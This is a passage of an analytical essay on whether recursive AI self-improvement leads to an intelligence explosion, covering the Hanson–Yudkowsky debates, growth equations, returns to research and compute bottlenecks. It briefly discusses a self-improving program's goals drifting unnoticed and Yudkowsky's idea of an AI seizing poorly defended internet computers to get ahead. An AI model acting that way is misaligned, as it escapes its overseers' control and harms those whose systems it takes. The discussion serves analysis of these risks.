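| Since the start | 200 | 100 | 2.0 |
| Since the first change | 160 | 60 | 2.7 |
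| Since the second change | 40 | 20 | 2.0 |

The program keeps the first change because it has done better since making it than over its whole life. It undoes the second because it has done worse since making that change than since making the first. No step requires a proof, so neither Gödel's theorem nor Löb's prevents the program from improving. Rice's theorem doesn't either, because the program only measures how it did on the tasks it met, not how it would do on all possible tasks.

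Schmidhuber considered the Gödel machine much more powerful in theory, and he was right that testing has drawbacks of its own. Fully testing how well a program will do over its entire life takes an entire life, so the machine can test only one program. A proof could show in advance how well the program will do. In practice a machine has to rely on shorter tests, perhaps running many copies at once, and the results may not carry over to the program's entire life.

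Yampolskiy wanted to measure self-improvement with intelligence tests suited to machines. Scores on these tests would have to correlate with general ability, because a program that keeps any change that raises its score might get better at the test without getting better at much else. The test would also have to get harder as the program improved, since further progress can't be measured once the program has a perfect score.

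The risk of a serious error also grows with each change. If each change that passes the tests has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious hidden flaw, the chance that a thousand changes all lack such a flaw is about 37 percent. For ten thousand changes, it is about 1 in 22,000. A later version may notice and repair a flaw that makes it less capable, since its results will be worse. A flaw that alters its goals is harder to correct, because the program will judge all later changes by the altered goals. The Gödel machine has an advantage here because it can change its goals only if it proves that the change is better by its present ones.

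Proof therefore matters more for keeping a mind's goals intact than for making it more intelligent. A machine that improved itself by trying changes and testing them could get far beyond its original design without knowing whether it would still want what its designers had wanted. The theorems don't resolve More's doubt about speed, since they don't determine how many changes a machine would have to try to find one that helped.

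## Does each improvement make the next one easier or harder?

A machine that improves itself by trying changes will probably find the easy improvements first. Hanson raised this problem on the extropian list in November 1996. Yudkowsky had argued that a smarter being is better able to invent still smarter beings, so that "everything goes to infinity". Hanson answered that this depends on how quickly getting smarter becomes harder. If it becomes harder fast enough, each generation will take longer than the last to make its improvement. He thought people knew far too little to rule this out.

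Yudkowsky replied with the doubling calculation from *Staring Into the Singularity*, the page he announced two days later. Every doubling of computer speed takes two years of the computers' own time in this calculation, so each takes half as many calendar years as the one before, and all of them are over within four calendar years. He called this "recursive Moore's Law" and claimed that it would outpace any increase in a task's difficulty.

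Hanson replied to Yudkowsky the next day that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that someone would have to argue in more detail that computer power doubles every two subjective years. The second point shows that Yudkowsky's reasoning is circular. His calculation assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work, but whether the task gets harder was the question in dispute.

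### When each doubling takes more work

Suppose that each doubling of speed takes *h* times as much work as the one before. The computers doing the work are twice as fast after every doubling, so each interval is *h*/2 times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes two years and *h* is less than 2, the total time for all the doublings is

2 + 2(h/2) + 2(h/2)² + … = 4/(2 − h) years

The table gives the results for several values of *h*. It also gives the returns to research, *r*, which is the number of times performance doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once.

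| Work for each doubling, as a multiple of the last (*h*) | Returns to research (*r*) | First three intervals in years | Time for all doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No finite value | 2, 1, 0.5 | 4 years |
| 1.5 | 1.7 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 | 8 years |
| 1.9 | 1.1 | 2, 1.9, 1.8 | 40 years |
| 2 | 1 | 2, 2, 2 | Never ends |
| 3 | 0.6 | 2, 3, 4.5 | Never ends |

The first row of the table shows Yudkowsky's scenario. At *h* = 2, the extra speed exactly cancels the extra difficulty, and computers keep doubling in speed every two years, as they did when people designed them. At *h* = 3, each doubling takes longer than the last, and ten doublings take about 227 years. Yudkowsky's claim that the growing speed can outpace the difficulty of any task is therefore false.

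But an explosion can happen even if each improvement is harder than the last, as long as the difficulty grows more slowly than the researchers' speed. Even a process that slows down can be far faster than human research. With *h* at 3, machines take 227 years to complete ten doublings, while a human team of constant size and speed would need about 59,000.

### Hanson's reasons for expecting harder problems

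In his comment for the 1998 symposium, Hanson described the scenario that he thought led many people to believe in an explosion. An engineer redesigns itself to be 1 percent smarter, so it does every mental task slightly faster, and the next 1 percent is no harder than the first. If the first improvement takes a year, intelligence becomes infinite after 101 years.

Hanson rejected the assumption that improvements stay equally difficult, because anyone who wants to become more productive starts with the easiest ones. Schools teach the most valuable ideas first, and although students also learn how to learn, the value of further schooling eventually falls. Factory workers get faster with practice, but their gains usually shrink over time. Engineers had used ever better computers for decades without speeding up Moore's law, so he inferred that their design problems had become harder as their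 tools improved.

Hanson also distinguished a higher level of output from faster growth. If everyone could suddenly do certain calculations in half the time, some kinds of production would become cheaper and the world would produce more. Output would jump once, and then the economy might grow at its old rate. Hanson was right about a single gain in intelligence, but Good's argument is about a gain that leads to further gains. To argue that those gains would stop, Hanson needed his other claim, that each further gain is harder to get.

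Hanson thought explosive growth was possible. His June 1998 paper, *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, modeled the world economy as having two modes. In the slow, familiar mode, people's preference for having things now rather than later limits the return on investment. In the fast mode, only the world's wealth limits how much people invest. He inferred from historical trends that the economy might switch to the fast mode in about 150 years.

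In a post of 18 September 1998, included in Finney et al., Hanson examined the doubling passage. He couldn't tell whether Yudkowsky meant the doubling time to depend on all the thinking in the world or only on the thinking that goes into computer research. The first reading fits history badly. The human population grew for a very long time without improving computers, and it had tripled since 1930 without a matching change in the doubling time. On the second reading, the doubling time should have shortened as more people worked on hardware, but Hanson believed it hadn't shortened in proportion, and he asked whether anyone had figures. He also doubted that twice as many researchers next year would halve the doubling time.

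This last doubt is weaker than the others, because doubling the number of researchers doesn't have the same effect as doubling the speed at which they think. Extra researchers repeat one another's work and have to wait for one another's results, while a researcher who thinks twice as fast does each step in half the time.

Damien Sullivan replied that the loop in Yudkowsky's story already existed, since engineers used one chip to design the next. He doubted that they could have built the chips of 1998 without the earlier ones. The next step was for computers to come up with the ideas too, but he saw no reason why this would be "explosive, as opposed to exponential."

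Yudkowsky then called the story an illustration, although two years earlier he had used it to settle an argument. He still considered it a "least-case argument" because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any gain in the quality of thought. Hanson told him that it was by far the most technical argument about timing on Yudkowsky's web pages, and that a lower bound needs a defense too. Hanson was right about the lower bound, because a scenario that leaves out some things that would speed progress up isn't cautious if it also leaves out the main thing that would slow it down.

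### A list of 10 percent improvements

At the end of September, Hanson proposed his own model in a thread called *AI big wins*. In it, an AI has a list of ideas for improving its code and some indication of which are most promising. Each idea either fails completely or makes the program 10 percent better, and the AI has to evaluate it and then implement it. As the AI improves, it does both jobs faster. But it tries the easiest and likeliest ideas first, so over time it has to evaluate more ideas to find one that works, and the ones that work take more effort to implement.

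Hanson gave no further numbers, but suppose the first successful idea takes ten days and makes the AI 10 percent faster. If the second idea takes 5 percent more work, the AI will finish it in about nine and a half days, and if it takes 15 percent more, in about ten and a half. The pace stays constant when the work rises by exactly 10 percent each time. Since a little over seven such improvements double the AI's speed, this is the same as *h* = 2.

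Yudkowsky welcomed this argument. He agreed that an AI at any one level of intelligence would have a burst of ideas and then level off, as EURISKO had. But he thought it would either get through its whole list in a few hours or get stuck in a run that would take centuries. In his view, the outcome depended on whether the AI reached the next level of intelligence before it ran out of ideas. He compared this to climbing a ladder on which each rung gives the climber longer arms. A climber who can't reach the next rung after a few tries will hang there until someone helps.

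He also attributed the steady pace of human science, which Hanson had used as evidence, to differences in ability among scientists. A genius eventually comes along to clear any obstacle, and no genius stays in their prime for long. If all physicists had the same ability, he wrote, they would get nowhere with gravitation until they were all Newtons, and would then remain Newtons until they all became Einsteins. The comparison explains why a single AI might progress in jumps, but it doesn't show how much harder it is to become an Einstein than to become a Newton.

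Hanson answered that programmers also have a list of ideas for new architectures and try the best ones first. Yudkowsky replied on 1 October that he meant the levels an AI pushes itself through, not the ones its programmers try. In his view, the AI comes up with a new list each time its intelligence jumps, and an AI that can't do this has stalled.

This was the real disagreement between Hanson and Yudkowsky. A smarter mind would presumably see ideas that its predecessor missed, which would make the next improvement easier than Hanson's single list suggests. But these ideas form a new list that starts where the old one ended, and even the easiest of them could be harder than anything on the old list. Yudkowsky gave a good reason to expect a lower value of *h*, but no reason to expect one below 2.

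Hanson also tried to turn the argument into equations. In his model, the AI divides its time between improving its hardware, its efficiency and its intelligence, and a separate function gives the rate of progress in each. Yudkowsky accepted this and claimed that, for any reasonable function *f*, the equation *y′ = f(y)* gives a curve that is "either flat or sharp", where *y* is the AI's ability and *y′* is the rate at which it rises.

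The claim is wrong. If ability, *y*, starts at 1 and its growth rate, *y′*, equals the square root of *y*, ability reaches 36 after ten units of time and 2,601 after a hundred. It never levels off, but its percentage growth keeps falling. With *y′ = y*, ability grows by the same percentage forever. With *y′ = y*², it becomes infinite after one unit of time. Yudkowsky thought *y′ = e^y* was more realistic, and this also reaches infinity in a finite time. But that equation is an extremely strong assumption, since raising ability from 10 to 20 would multiply the rate of progress by about 22,000, and he had no data to support it.

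### The idea-production equation

Economists had been studying nearly the same equation to explain why growth continues. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply a version that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to progress in AI:

Ȧ = L^λ × A^(1−β)

- A is the level of technology. For AI it is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when programmers find a way to train an equally capable model with half the computing power.
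- Ȧ, pronounced "A-dot", is the amount by which A rises per unit of time.
- L is the amount of research labor.
- λ (lambda) measures how much extra labor helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make it only 1.4 times as fast, perhaps because they duplicate one another's work.
- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is 0, a team of constant size improves the technology by the same percentage every year. If β is above 0, the percentage falls as A rises.

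With a fixed number of human researchers, growth slows whenever β is above 0. Now suppose AI does all the research. More efficient programs let the same computers run more copies of the AI, or faster ones, so we can assume that L rises in proportion to A. Putting A in place of L and dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

Ȧ/A = A^(λ−β)

The growth rate rises with A if λ is larger than β, stays constant if they are equal, and falls if λ is smaller. When research effort grows steadily, λ/β equals *r*, so the threshold for accelerating growth is *r* = 1. With λ set to 1, the work for each doubling in the earlier table, *h*, corresponds to 2^β, so *h* = 2 gives β = 1 and *r* = 1.

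Much of the later dispute depends on the difference between these two cases. Evidence that ideas are getting harder to find is evidence that β is above 0. If β is above 0, a constant number of people can't sustain a technology's growth rate, but machines might, because they would also supply more and more of the labor.

### Eighteen times as many researchers

The figures Hanson asked for took nearly two decades to appear. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) treat growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity. They estimate the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. They find that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, and report the same pattern across a range of industries, products and firms. The Register's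 *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), reporting on an earlier version of the paper, puts the fall in chip researchers' productivity at about 6.8 percent a year, a rate that produces an 18-fold fall in a little over forty years.

Hanson was therefore right that the doubling time had not shortened as the number of researchers grew. The size of the result points toward an intelligence explosion, though people often cite it as evidence against one. Forty-two years contain about 21 doublings, and if research effort rose 18-fold over that period, each doubling took only about 15 percent more work than the one before. That makes *h* about 1.15 and *r* about 5. If computers had taken over the research under those conditions, all the doublings together would have taken 4.7 years instead of Yudkowsky's four.

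This calculation ignores the help that engineers got from their computers, which became about two million times as powerful over the 21 doublings, assuming speed rose with chip density. If an engineer's real contribution had risen in proportion, each doubling would have taken 2.3 times as much work as the last, and *h* would be above the threshold. The truth presumably lies between these two extremes, because computers help chip designers a lot, but a computer a thousand times as fast doesn't let a designer finish a thousand times as soon.

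*Sustained Strong Recursion*, a post Yudkowsky wrote for his 2008 debate with Hanson, responds to readers who had told him that Moore's law was already recursive, since chip engineers use computers. Yudkowsky asks how much more slowly the next generation of chips would arrive if Intel's engineers had only the computers of 1998, and how much sooner if they had those of 2018. The thought experiment is a good one because it considers how much better computers speed up chip design, not just whether they do. If computers ten years more advanced would speed up the engineers only a little, then most of the work still depends on human thought, and past progress can't show what would happen once computers did the thinking as well.

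Hanson drew a different lesson from tools in the same debate, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). He described "storms" in which a set of tools improve one another, and argued that these usually run out quickly. His view fits the ordinary history of technology, but few of those tools could do any of the inventing, so they are not a close comparison for designed minds.

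Chips also differ from software in that a company has to build a factory to find out whether a new process works, and a faster designer doesn't get the factory built sooner. An *r* of 5 for chip density is therefore poor evidence about how quickly machines could improve chips, and even weaker evidence about how quickly they could improve minds.

### Fermi's pile

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) finally stated the problem in a form close to Hanson's. He asked what returns a mind gets from investing its intelligence in becoming more intelligent, and he illustrated the possible answers by analogy with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942.

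In a reactor, a neutron splits a uranium atom, which releases more neutrons. The average number of new neutrons each one leads to is called *k*. As in the seed AI example, the reaction sustains itself only if *k* is at least 1. Fermi's pile had a *k* of 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes until the team shut it down after 28 minutes. Growth was this slow because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons came out late, and without them, *k* would have been just below 1. If the prompt neutrons, which come out immediately, had given a *k* of 1.0006 on their own, the number of neutrons would have doubled every tenth of a second.

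Yudkowsky warned that uranium atoms are not intelligent and that he was not arguing by analogy, but the nuclear pile does show how much the length of each cycle matters. An AI that has to wait for new chip factories might sustain its own improvement for decades. An AI that can improve by rewriting its code or buying time on existing computers has a much shorter cycle.

He described three outcomes:

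- **Fizzle** (*k* below 1). Many problems take exponentially more computing power for each equal step in performance. The return on an amount of work *w* is then only log(*w*). With *w* at 1,000, the first return is about 6.908, and reinvesting it raises the return to only 6.915. Millions of machines as able as von Neumann would accomplish little more than one.
- **Combustion** (*k* slightly above 1). The world economy has long grown at a roughly exponential rate, and AIs join it as more workers. They raise the growth rate gradually, until the economy doubles somewhere between every month and every year. Yudkowsky attributed this view to Hanson, while noting that Hanson had not confirmed it.
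- **Explosion** (prompt *k* well above 1). An AI can invest its gains in a larger and faster mind at once, which no human inventor could do, so its growth should be much steeper than that of any human society.

Yudkowsky's evidence for the explosion came from human evolution. If intelligence became exponentially harder to improve, later steps should have taken far longer than earlier ones. But the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He admitted that this summary was "incredibly oversimplified".

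The evolutionary evidence counts against a barrier just below the human level, at least for natural selection, but it is harder to apply to designers. The time selection needs depends on the pressure on the species as well as the difficulty of the problem. An engineer may easily make some changes that selection could never make, but may also run out of ideas where selection would continue. The evolutionary record also ends at the human level, and the argument is about what happens above it.

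He wanted each side to write down its curve of returns and say which observations would refute that curve. He did not claim that anyone could calculate *k* for minds as Fermi had for neutrons.

### Thorstad and the chess ratings

Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* is the most developed recent case for low returns. He argues that a claim of sustained, accelerating growth in intelligence needs strong evidence, since few processes accelerate for long. One of his main reasons for doubt is that new ideas are getting harder to find, and here he relies on Bloom and colleagues' study of chips. He also argues that exponential gains in hardware have often brought only linear gains in what computers can do.

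Chess is the standard example of the last point, and CITP used it in its series on the singularity. The computing power and algorithms behind chess programs improved exponentially, but the programs' ratings rose only linearly. CITP added that even exponential growth need not be an explosion, since a savings account that pays 1 percent interest grows exponentially and nobody expects it to make its owner unimaginably rich.

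The straight line depends partly on how people score chess. On the Elo scale, a gain of 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten. A program that gains 50 points every year therefore doubles its odds about every two and a half years, so its progress is linear in rating points but exponential in odds. Hutter and Walsh had already noted that the form of growth can depend on the scale used to measure it. Chess ratings don't show how much a given gain improves a machine's ability to do research, which is what matters for an intelligence explosion.

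Thorstad's case succeeds against the 1996 version of the argument, in which every doubling takes the same effort. But rising difficulty alone doesn't establish his conclusion, which requires *r* to be below 1 for AI research. An 18-fold rise in effort over 21 doublings of chip density is compatible with an *r* well above 1.

### The estimates for AI software

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson asked in a 2025 report whether automated AI research would cause an intelligence explosion through better software alone. They looked at how many times the efficiency of AI software had doubled for each doubling of research effort, and argued that this number, *r*, could well be above 1. In a companion model that year, Davidson and Tom Houlden assumed that *r* lies between 0.4 and 3.6, with a central value of 1.2.

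These figures leave very different outcomes possible. If AI did all the research and the first doubling took two years, all the doublings would be over in about five years with *r* at 3.6, and in about 18 years with *r* at 1.2. With *r* at 0.4, each doubling would take nearly three times as long as the one before.

Small errors in the inputs can move the result across the threshold. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the training effort needed to match GPT-2's basic text prediction fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about nine and a half doublings of efficiency. If cumulative research effort doubled seven times in those years, *r* would be about 1.35. If it doubled ten times, *r* would be about 0.95. Outsiders don't know which is closer, because AI companies publish little about what they spend on each part of their research. Matching an old model with less training effort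 is also only one kind of progress, and it leaves out most of what newer models can do that GPT-2 couldn't.

A larger difficulty is that computing power for experiments grew along with the number of researchers. Some of the progress these estimates credit to researchers may have come from the extra computing power. If machines added much more thinking but no more computing power for experiments, returns could be much lower than the historical figures suggest.

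Cunningham and colleagues, nine economists and AI researchers, cite Eth and Davidson among studies finding that past software progress does not meet the condition for acceleration "without additional feedback loops". This finding is consistent with an *r* above 1. It means only that β is above 0, so if humans did all the research, their number would have to grow to keep up the pace.

Their own model adds the missing loop. It uses elasticities, each of which is the percentage change in one quantity that results from a 1 percent change in another. Better algorithms affect the rate of discovery in two ways. They change how hard the next discovery is, and they make AI systems more capable of helping with further research. The researchers multiply the elasticities along the second loop to get its strength, then add the first, direct effect. If the total is above 1, progress accelerates even without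 any growth in people or computers.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that algorithms that are 1 percent more efficient raise the rate of discovery by 0.4 percent directly. They also make AI systems 0.5 percent more capable, and each 1 percent of capability adds 0.8 percent to the rate of discovery. The total is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8, which is below 1, so growth slows. If the systems became more useful to researchers, so that each 1 percent of capability added 1.4 percent, the total would be 1.1 and growth would accelerate, even though the problems were just as hard as before.

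To apply the model, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests. They calculate that progress would become self-sustaining if each additional point on the index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They estimate that each point has raised productivity by about 9 percent since coding agents appeared, based on reports of how much AI speeds up engineers. At that rate, doubling researchers' productivity takes eight points, instead of the five it would take at 15 percent.

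So the loop was probably too weak to sustain itself in September 2026, but the same paper finds ample evidence that it had been getting stronger. The gap between 9 and 15 percent is not large compared with the possible error in either number. The 9 percent depends on reports of engineers' productivity, which may not reflect how much faster research as a whole moves. The 15 percent depends on estimates of the same returns that earlier studies could place only within a wide range. The paper calls its calculation tentative and stresses the "vast uncertainty" in both the data and the model.

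Even a total above 1 might not last, because elasticities can change. Progress could accelerate for a while and then slow when people, data or computing power ran short. A system might also improve rapidly at the measurable parts of AI research but much more slowly at the rest of what people do, or even at research without a clear score. The paper uses "intelligence explosion" only for capabilities that become infinite in finite time, but its condition for acceleration doesn't guarantee that outcome.

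The speed of progress is also a poor guide to whether a field has crossed the threshold. In the model of *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), more productive researchers can speed up progress without making it self-amplifying, and a system can become self-amplifying before anyone sees it accelerate. When several organizations share their improvements, the field can cross the threshold even though none of them would alone. To detect the change, an outsider would therefore have to look for doublings that arrive sooner and sooner while the number of researchers and computers stays the same. But the AI industry has been adding both throughout the period the estimates cover.

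## What besides intelligence would limit the speed?

Even if better designs were easy to find, a machine would need more than ideas to change the world. This was Max More's second objection in 1998. He allowed that a superintelligence might arrive suddenly, but doubted that everything would change within days or weeks. It would have to run experiments and wait for the results, raise money, get factories to make things and persuade people to cooperate. More wrote that he expected "a Surge, not a Singularity." He thought the superintelligence would join the economy and speed it up a little, while working mostly at the pace of the slower organizations around it.

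He cited computers as evidence. Businesses had used them for decades, but he thought productivity had begun to rise visibly only in the last few years, once businesses had reorganized their work around the machines. He also thought a few superintelligences would hardly affect the growth of the world economy, while a large number might speed it up considerably.

Suppose a research project takes ten months, eight for thinking and two for waiting on experiments. A mind that thinks a thousand times as fast finishes the thinking in about six hours, but the project still takes about two months. The project is only five times as fast as before, and thinking even faster would barely shorten it. To do better, the mind has to find a way to use fewer or shorter experiments.

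More's objection is mainly about how fast a superintelligence could change the world. It applies to the growth of intelligence only if designing a better mind also requires slow steps, such as building new chip factories. It is therefore stronger against Vinge's picture of a world transformed in a month or two than against Good's chain of machines.

### How small can a self-sufficient group be?

Anders Sandberg asked in his comment for the symposium how large a group must be to keep developing technology indefinitely on its own. As knowledge grows, nobody can master all of it, so people specialize, and a single product may need specialists from many fields. A group can hire the specialists it lacks, but this makes it larger. Sandberg guessed that the minimum size was somewhere between the population of a small nation and the entire world economy. If so, a small group would find it very hard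 to get far ahead of everyone else in all areas.

Designed minds would remove part of this difficulty. People specialize because learning a field takes years, but a machine that had learned every field could copy itself to do every job. It couldn't copy the equipment so easily. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the finest patterns on today's chips, and it buys parts from thousands of suppliers. A mind that knew everything these firms know would still have to build factories like theirs or trade with them.

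Gregory Benford, a physicist and novelist who also commented, thought that any runaway would meet resistance, such as breakdowns and power failures, and that beings who had surpassed humans would still need to deal with people to get anything physical done. In his reply, Vinge found it plausible that such beings would soon have their own infrastructure. He told Sandberg that he expected an era of "instant" or "throw-away" infrastructure, so superior and so easy to install that people would adopt it however much they had invested in the old kind. This assumes very fast manufacturing, which More doubted.

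### Faster simulations and faster factories

Vinge expected a fast transition because computers were beginning to run simulations faster than brains can. Hanson objected that progress had sped up enormously over a hundred thousand years while brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had become far faster over the last century without much increase in the rate of progress. Hal Finney replied in one of the posts in Finney and colleagues that simulations could also be larger and more realistic than anything a person can imagine, that they might have little effect until they passed some threshold, and that the world might still have too little computing power for the effect to show. Hanson agreed that computers would make a difference, but he did not think it was obviously large enough to produce the very rapid growth Vinge described. Finney also wondered whether laboratories might produce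 ideas faster than society could absorb them. Hanson answered that this had long been normal, because people have always had many more ideas than they could put into practice.

Simulation can replace an experiment only if people already know the relevant laws and have enough computing power for the calculation. A program can also learn from past experiments to predict new results. DeepMind's AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shape of a protein in minutes, while a laboratory might need months or years to determine it. But AlphaFold learned to do so from more than 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had determined over about half a century. A superintelligence could presumably learn more from the same data, but it would still lack facts that nobody had measured.

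Yudkowsky's argument relied on nanotechnology. If tiny machines could build almost anything molecule by molecule, including copies of themselves, a superintelligence would not have to wait for ordinary industry. In his post of 18 September 1998, he estimated that with a brain's worth of computing power and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he could have a superhuman intelligence running within five years, and that the singularity would follow between one hour and one year later. He admitted that he had only an amateur's grasp of nanotechnology and wrote that Drexler had "assured" him that fast infrastructures exist. In return, he offered to assure Drexler, if Drexler was worried about programming very fast computers, that doing so seemed more probable than nanotechnology.

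Drexler had published detailed calculations showing that such machines were physically possible. But an estimate of one hour to one year also requires a new mind to get the first of them built almost at once with existing equipment. Yudkowsky relied on Drexler for this part of the argument too. Two days earlier, however, Hanson had observed that Drexler had privately expressed dramatic opinions about how soon nanotechnology would come and how fast things would then change, but had not, to Hanson's knowledge, defended them in public.

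More had allowed for this possibility, writing that physical changes would take time unless full-blown nanotechnology and robotics appeared before the superintelligence. Bostrom thought that nanotechnology and superintelligence would each lead to the other fairly soon. He expected that with superintelligence alone, much might still change very quickly, but the Earth would not become a giant computer in a few days.

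Nanotechnology of this kind does not exist yet. Chemists can make simple molecular machines, and three of them shared a Nobel Prize for it in 2016, but nobody has built a general-purpose molecular factory. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) lists large-scale "atom-by-atom manufacturing" among the technologies that advanced AI might bring forward by years or decades. A superintelligence might develop this technology but would not find it ready to use, so it would first have to get through the slow experiments that nanotechnology was supposed to make unnecessary.

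The same 22 writers, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, accept much of More's objection. They think even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments take time, special materials need new supply chains, and companies must comply with regulations.

### Could one project outrun the world economy?

In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated whether a single AI project could overtake everyone else. Both thought very fast change was possible, but Hanson expected it to spread through the whole economy, while Yudkowsky thought it could happen inside one project.

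Hanson and Yudkowsky begin with UberTool, a company Hanson made up. It has found tools that can improve one another, and it asks investors for millions to fund a burst of improvement. It plans to keep the main results to itself until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asks what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

Of the people Hanson knew, Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying this. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools for thought. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the first mouse they had seen, along with hypertext, video conferencing and email. Engelbart understood what was coming long before most people did, and his team used its own tools to build better ones. Yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up.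 Its tools had not made it radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why anyone should fear a small team of AIs if nobody should have feared that Engelbart's team would take over the world.

Hanson then listed what affects how far one competitor can get ahead of the rest. Its lead is larger if early wins make later ones easier, or if quality depends on a few crucial choices. The lead is smaller if rivals can learn what it is doing, or if competitors share standards or supply one another with parts, since the winner's gains then also benefit its suppliers. Historically, our form of life seems to have eliminated every trace of any other, but farming and industry produced much less lopsided results. Hanson thought this was mainly because information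 had come to leak more easily, and he took it as a good sign for the future.

Yudkowsky thought farming set too low a standard for an innovation of this size and pointed instead to two earlier "world takeovers", by the first self-copying molecules and by human brains. He agreed with all the factors on Hanson's list but added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its further work. He thought recursivity and the way early gains add up explained why human brains had taken over and Engelbart had not. A computer mouse does little to improve the thinking behind the next invention, while an AI that improves itself becomes a better inventor. He added that an AI might seize poorly defended computers on the internet and then defend them against other AIs, whereas many people can use a good design at once unless a patent prevents it.

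Hanson was not sure he understood recursivity, and he didn't see why AIs would gain more from their early successes than human teams with good tools. He and Yudkowsky never settled this point. Their old dispute over whether intelligence depends on a few insights or many also mattered here, because one team can get much further ahead when a few choices decide the result.

Each precedent differs from an AI project in a way that favors the argument of the person who cited it. Farmers and manufacturers could watch their rivals and copy them, but chimpanzees couldn't copy human brains. A modern AI company falls somewhere in between, because competitors can hire its staff and study its products but can't examine a system it uses only internally. Engelbart's failure is weak evidence about AI, for the reason Yudkowsky gave, but it is better evidence against assuming that whoever first understands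 a cycle of improvement will profit most from it.

Even a project far ahead of everyone else in software would have to buy chips and electricity from the rest of the world. Hanson called the habit of imagining future systems that make everything they need "dreams of autarky" (self-sufficiency). In 2008, as in 1998, nanotechnology was the most obvious way for a project to become self-sufficient.

### Many researchers and a fixed number of computers

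More's objection should affect AI research less than any other field, because better software needs no new factories. But researchers need computers for experiments, since they usually can't tell whether an idea will work until they have trained a network with it. The modern dispute is about whether machines could speed up AI research if computing power stayed the same.

Economists describe such cases by the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If computing becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to researchers, and companies respond by using 2 percent more of it per researcher, the elasticity is 2. Above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and plenty of one can largely make up for a shortage of the other. Below 1, they are complements, and the scarce one limits the result. The usual formula is

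Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

- Y is the pace of progress, as a multiple of today's.
- K is the computing power for experiments, and L is the amount of research labor. Both are 1 today.
- α (alpha) is the weight of computing power, between 0 and 1.
- ρ (rho) is an exponent that sets how easily one input replaces the other. The elasticity is 1/(1 − ρ).

Suppose that the weights are equal and ρ is −1, which makes the elasticity 0.5. With K fixed at 1, the formula becomes

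Y = 1/(½ + ½ × 1/L) = 2L/(L + 1)

Doubling the labor raises the pace to 1.33 times its original level, ten times as much labor raises it to 1.82 times, and a thousand times as much raises it to 1.998 times. No amount of labor can more than double it. The arithmetic is the same as in the ten-month project, except that experiments now take half the time instead of a fifth. The ceiling therefore also depends on the weights. If computing power had a weight of 0.1, the ceiling would be ten times the original pace.

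The table keeps the weights equal and varies the exponent.

| Exponent (ρ) | Elasticity | Pace with 100 times the labor | Pace with a million times the labor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 6.0 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 7.7 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 1,000 | None |

Researchers at Epoch AI used this reasoning to argue against an explosion driven by software alone. They cited a 2014 estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity between labor and capital in American manufacturing, which corresponds to an exponent of about −0.4. If AI research had a similar elasticity, even an unlimited number of artificial researchers would make it less than six times as fast.

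Tom Davidson answered them in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He objected that the manufacturing estimates come from cases where the ratio of labor to capital varied by a factor of about two, while an intelligence explosion would multiply research labor many thousands of times. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, perhaps because firms gradually find ways of working that suit the inputs they have. Human firms take years to do this, but he thought fast-thinking AIs might do it in days or weeks.

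Davidson also argued that the scarce input is experiments rather than computing power. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. A skeptic can reply that only experiments close in size to the largest models are informative, and that these experiments grow with the models. But according to Forethought, the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of computing power for AI, so the number of such experiments the world could run has fallen over ten years. If these experiments were the bottleneck, progress should have slowed. This argument is good against the strictest version of the skeptic's view but weaker against a milder one, because the number of researchers and the total computing power rose over the same years and could have hidden a slowdown.

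His estimate of the exponent rests largely on intuition. He found it implausible that unlimited superintelligent researchers could speed up progress less than tenfold, since they could design better experiments, run smaller ones and stop unpromising ones early. He therefore inferred that the exponent was most likely between −0.2 and 0, but conceded that a skeptic could accept a lower maximum speedup. As the table shows, the choice of exponent within this range matters little at first but a great deal as labor grows. With a hundred times the labor, the pace is 6 at one end of the range and 10 at the other, but with a million times the labor it is 24 or 1,000. He put the chance of a very large software explosion, one that raised effective training compute at least 100,000-fold within a year on existing hardware, at 10 to 40 percent.

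### Two measurements that disagree

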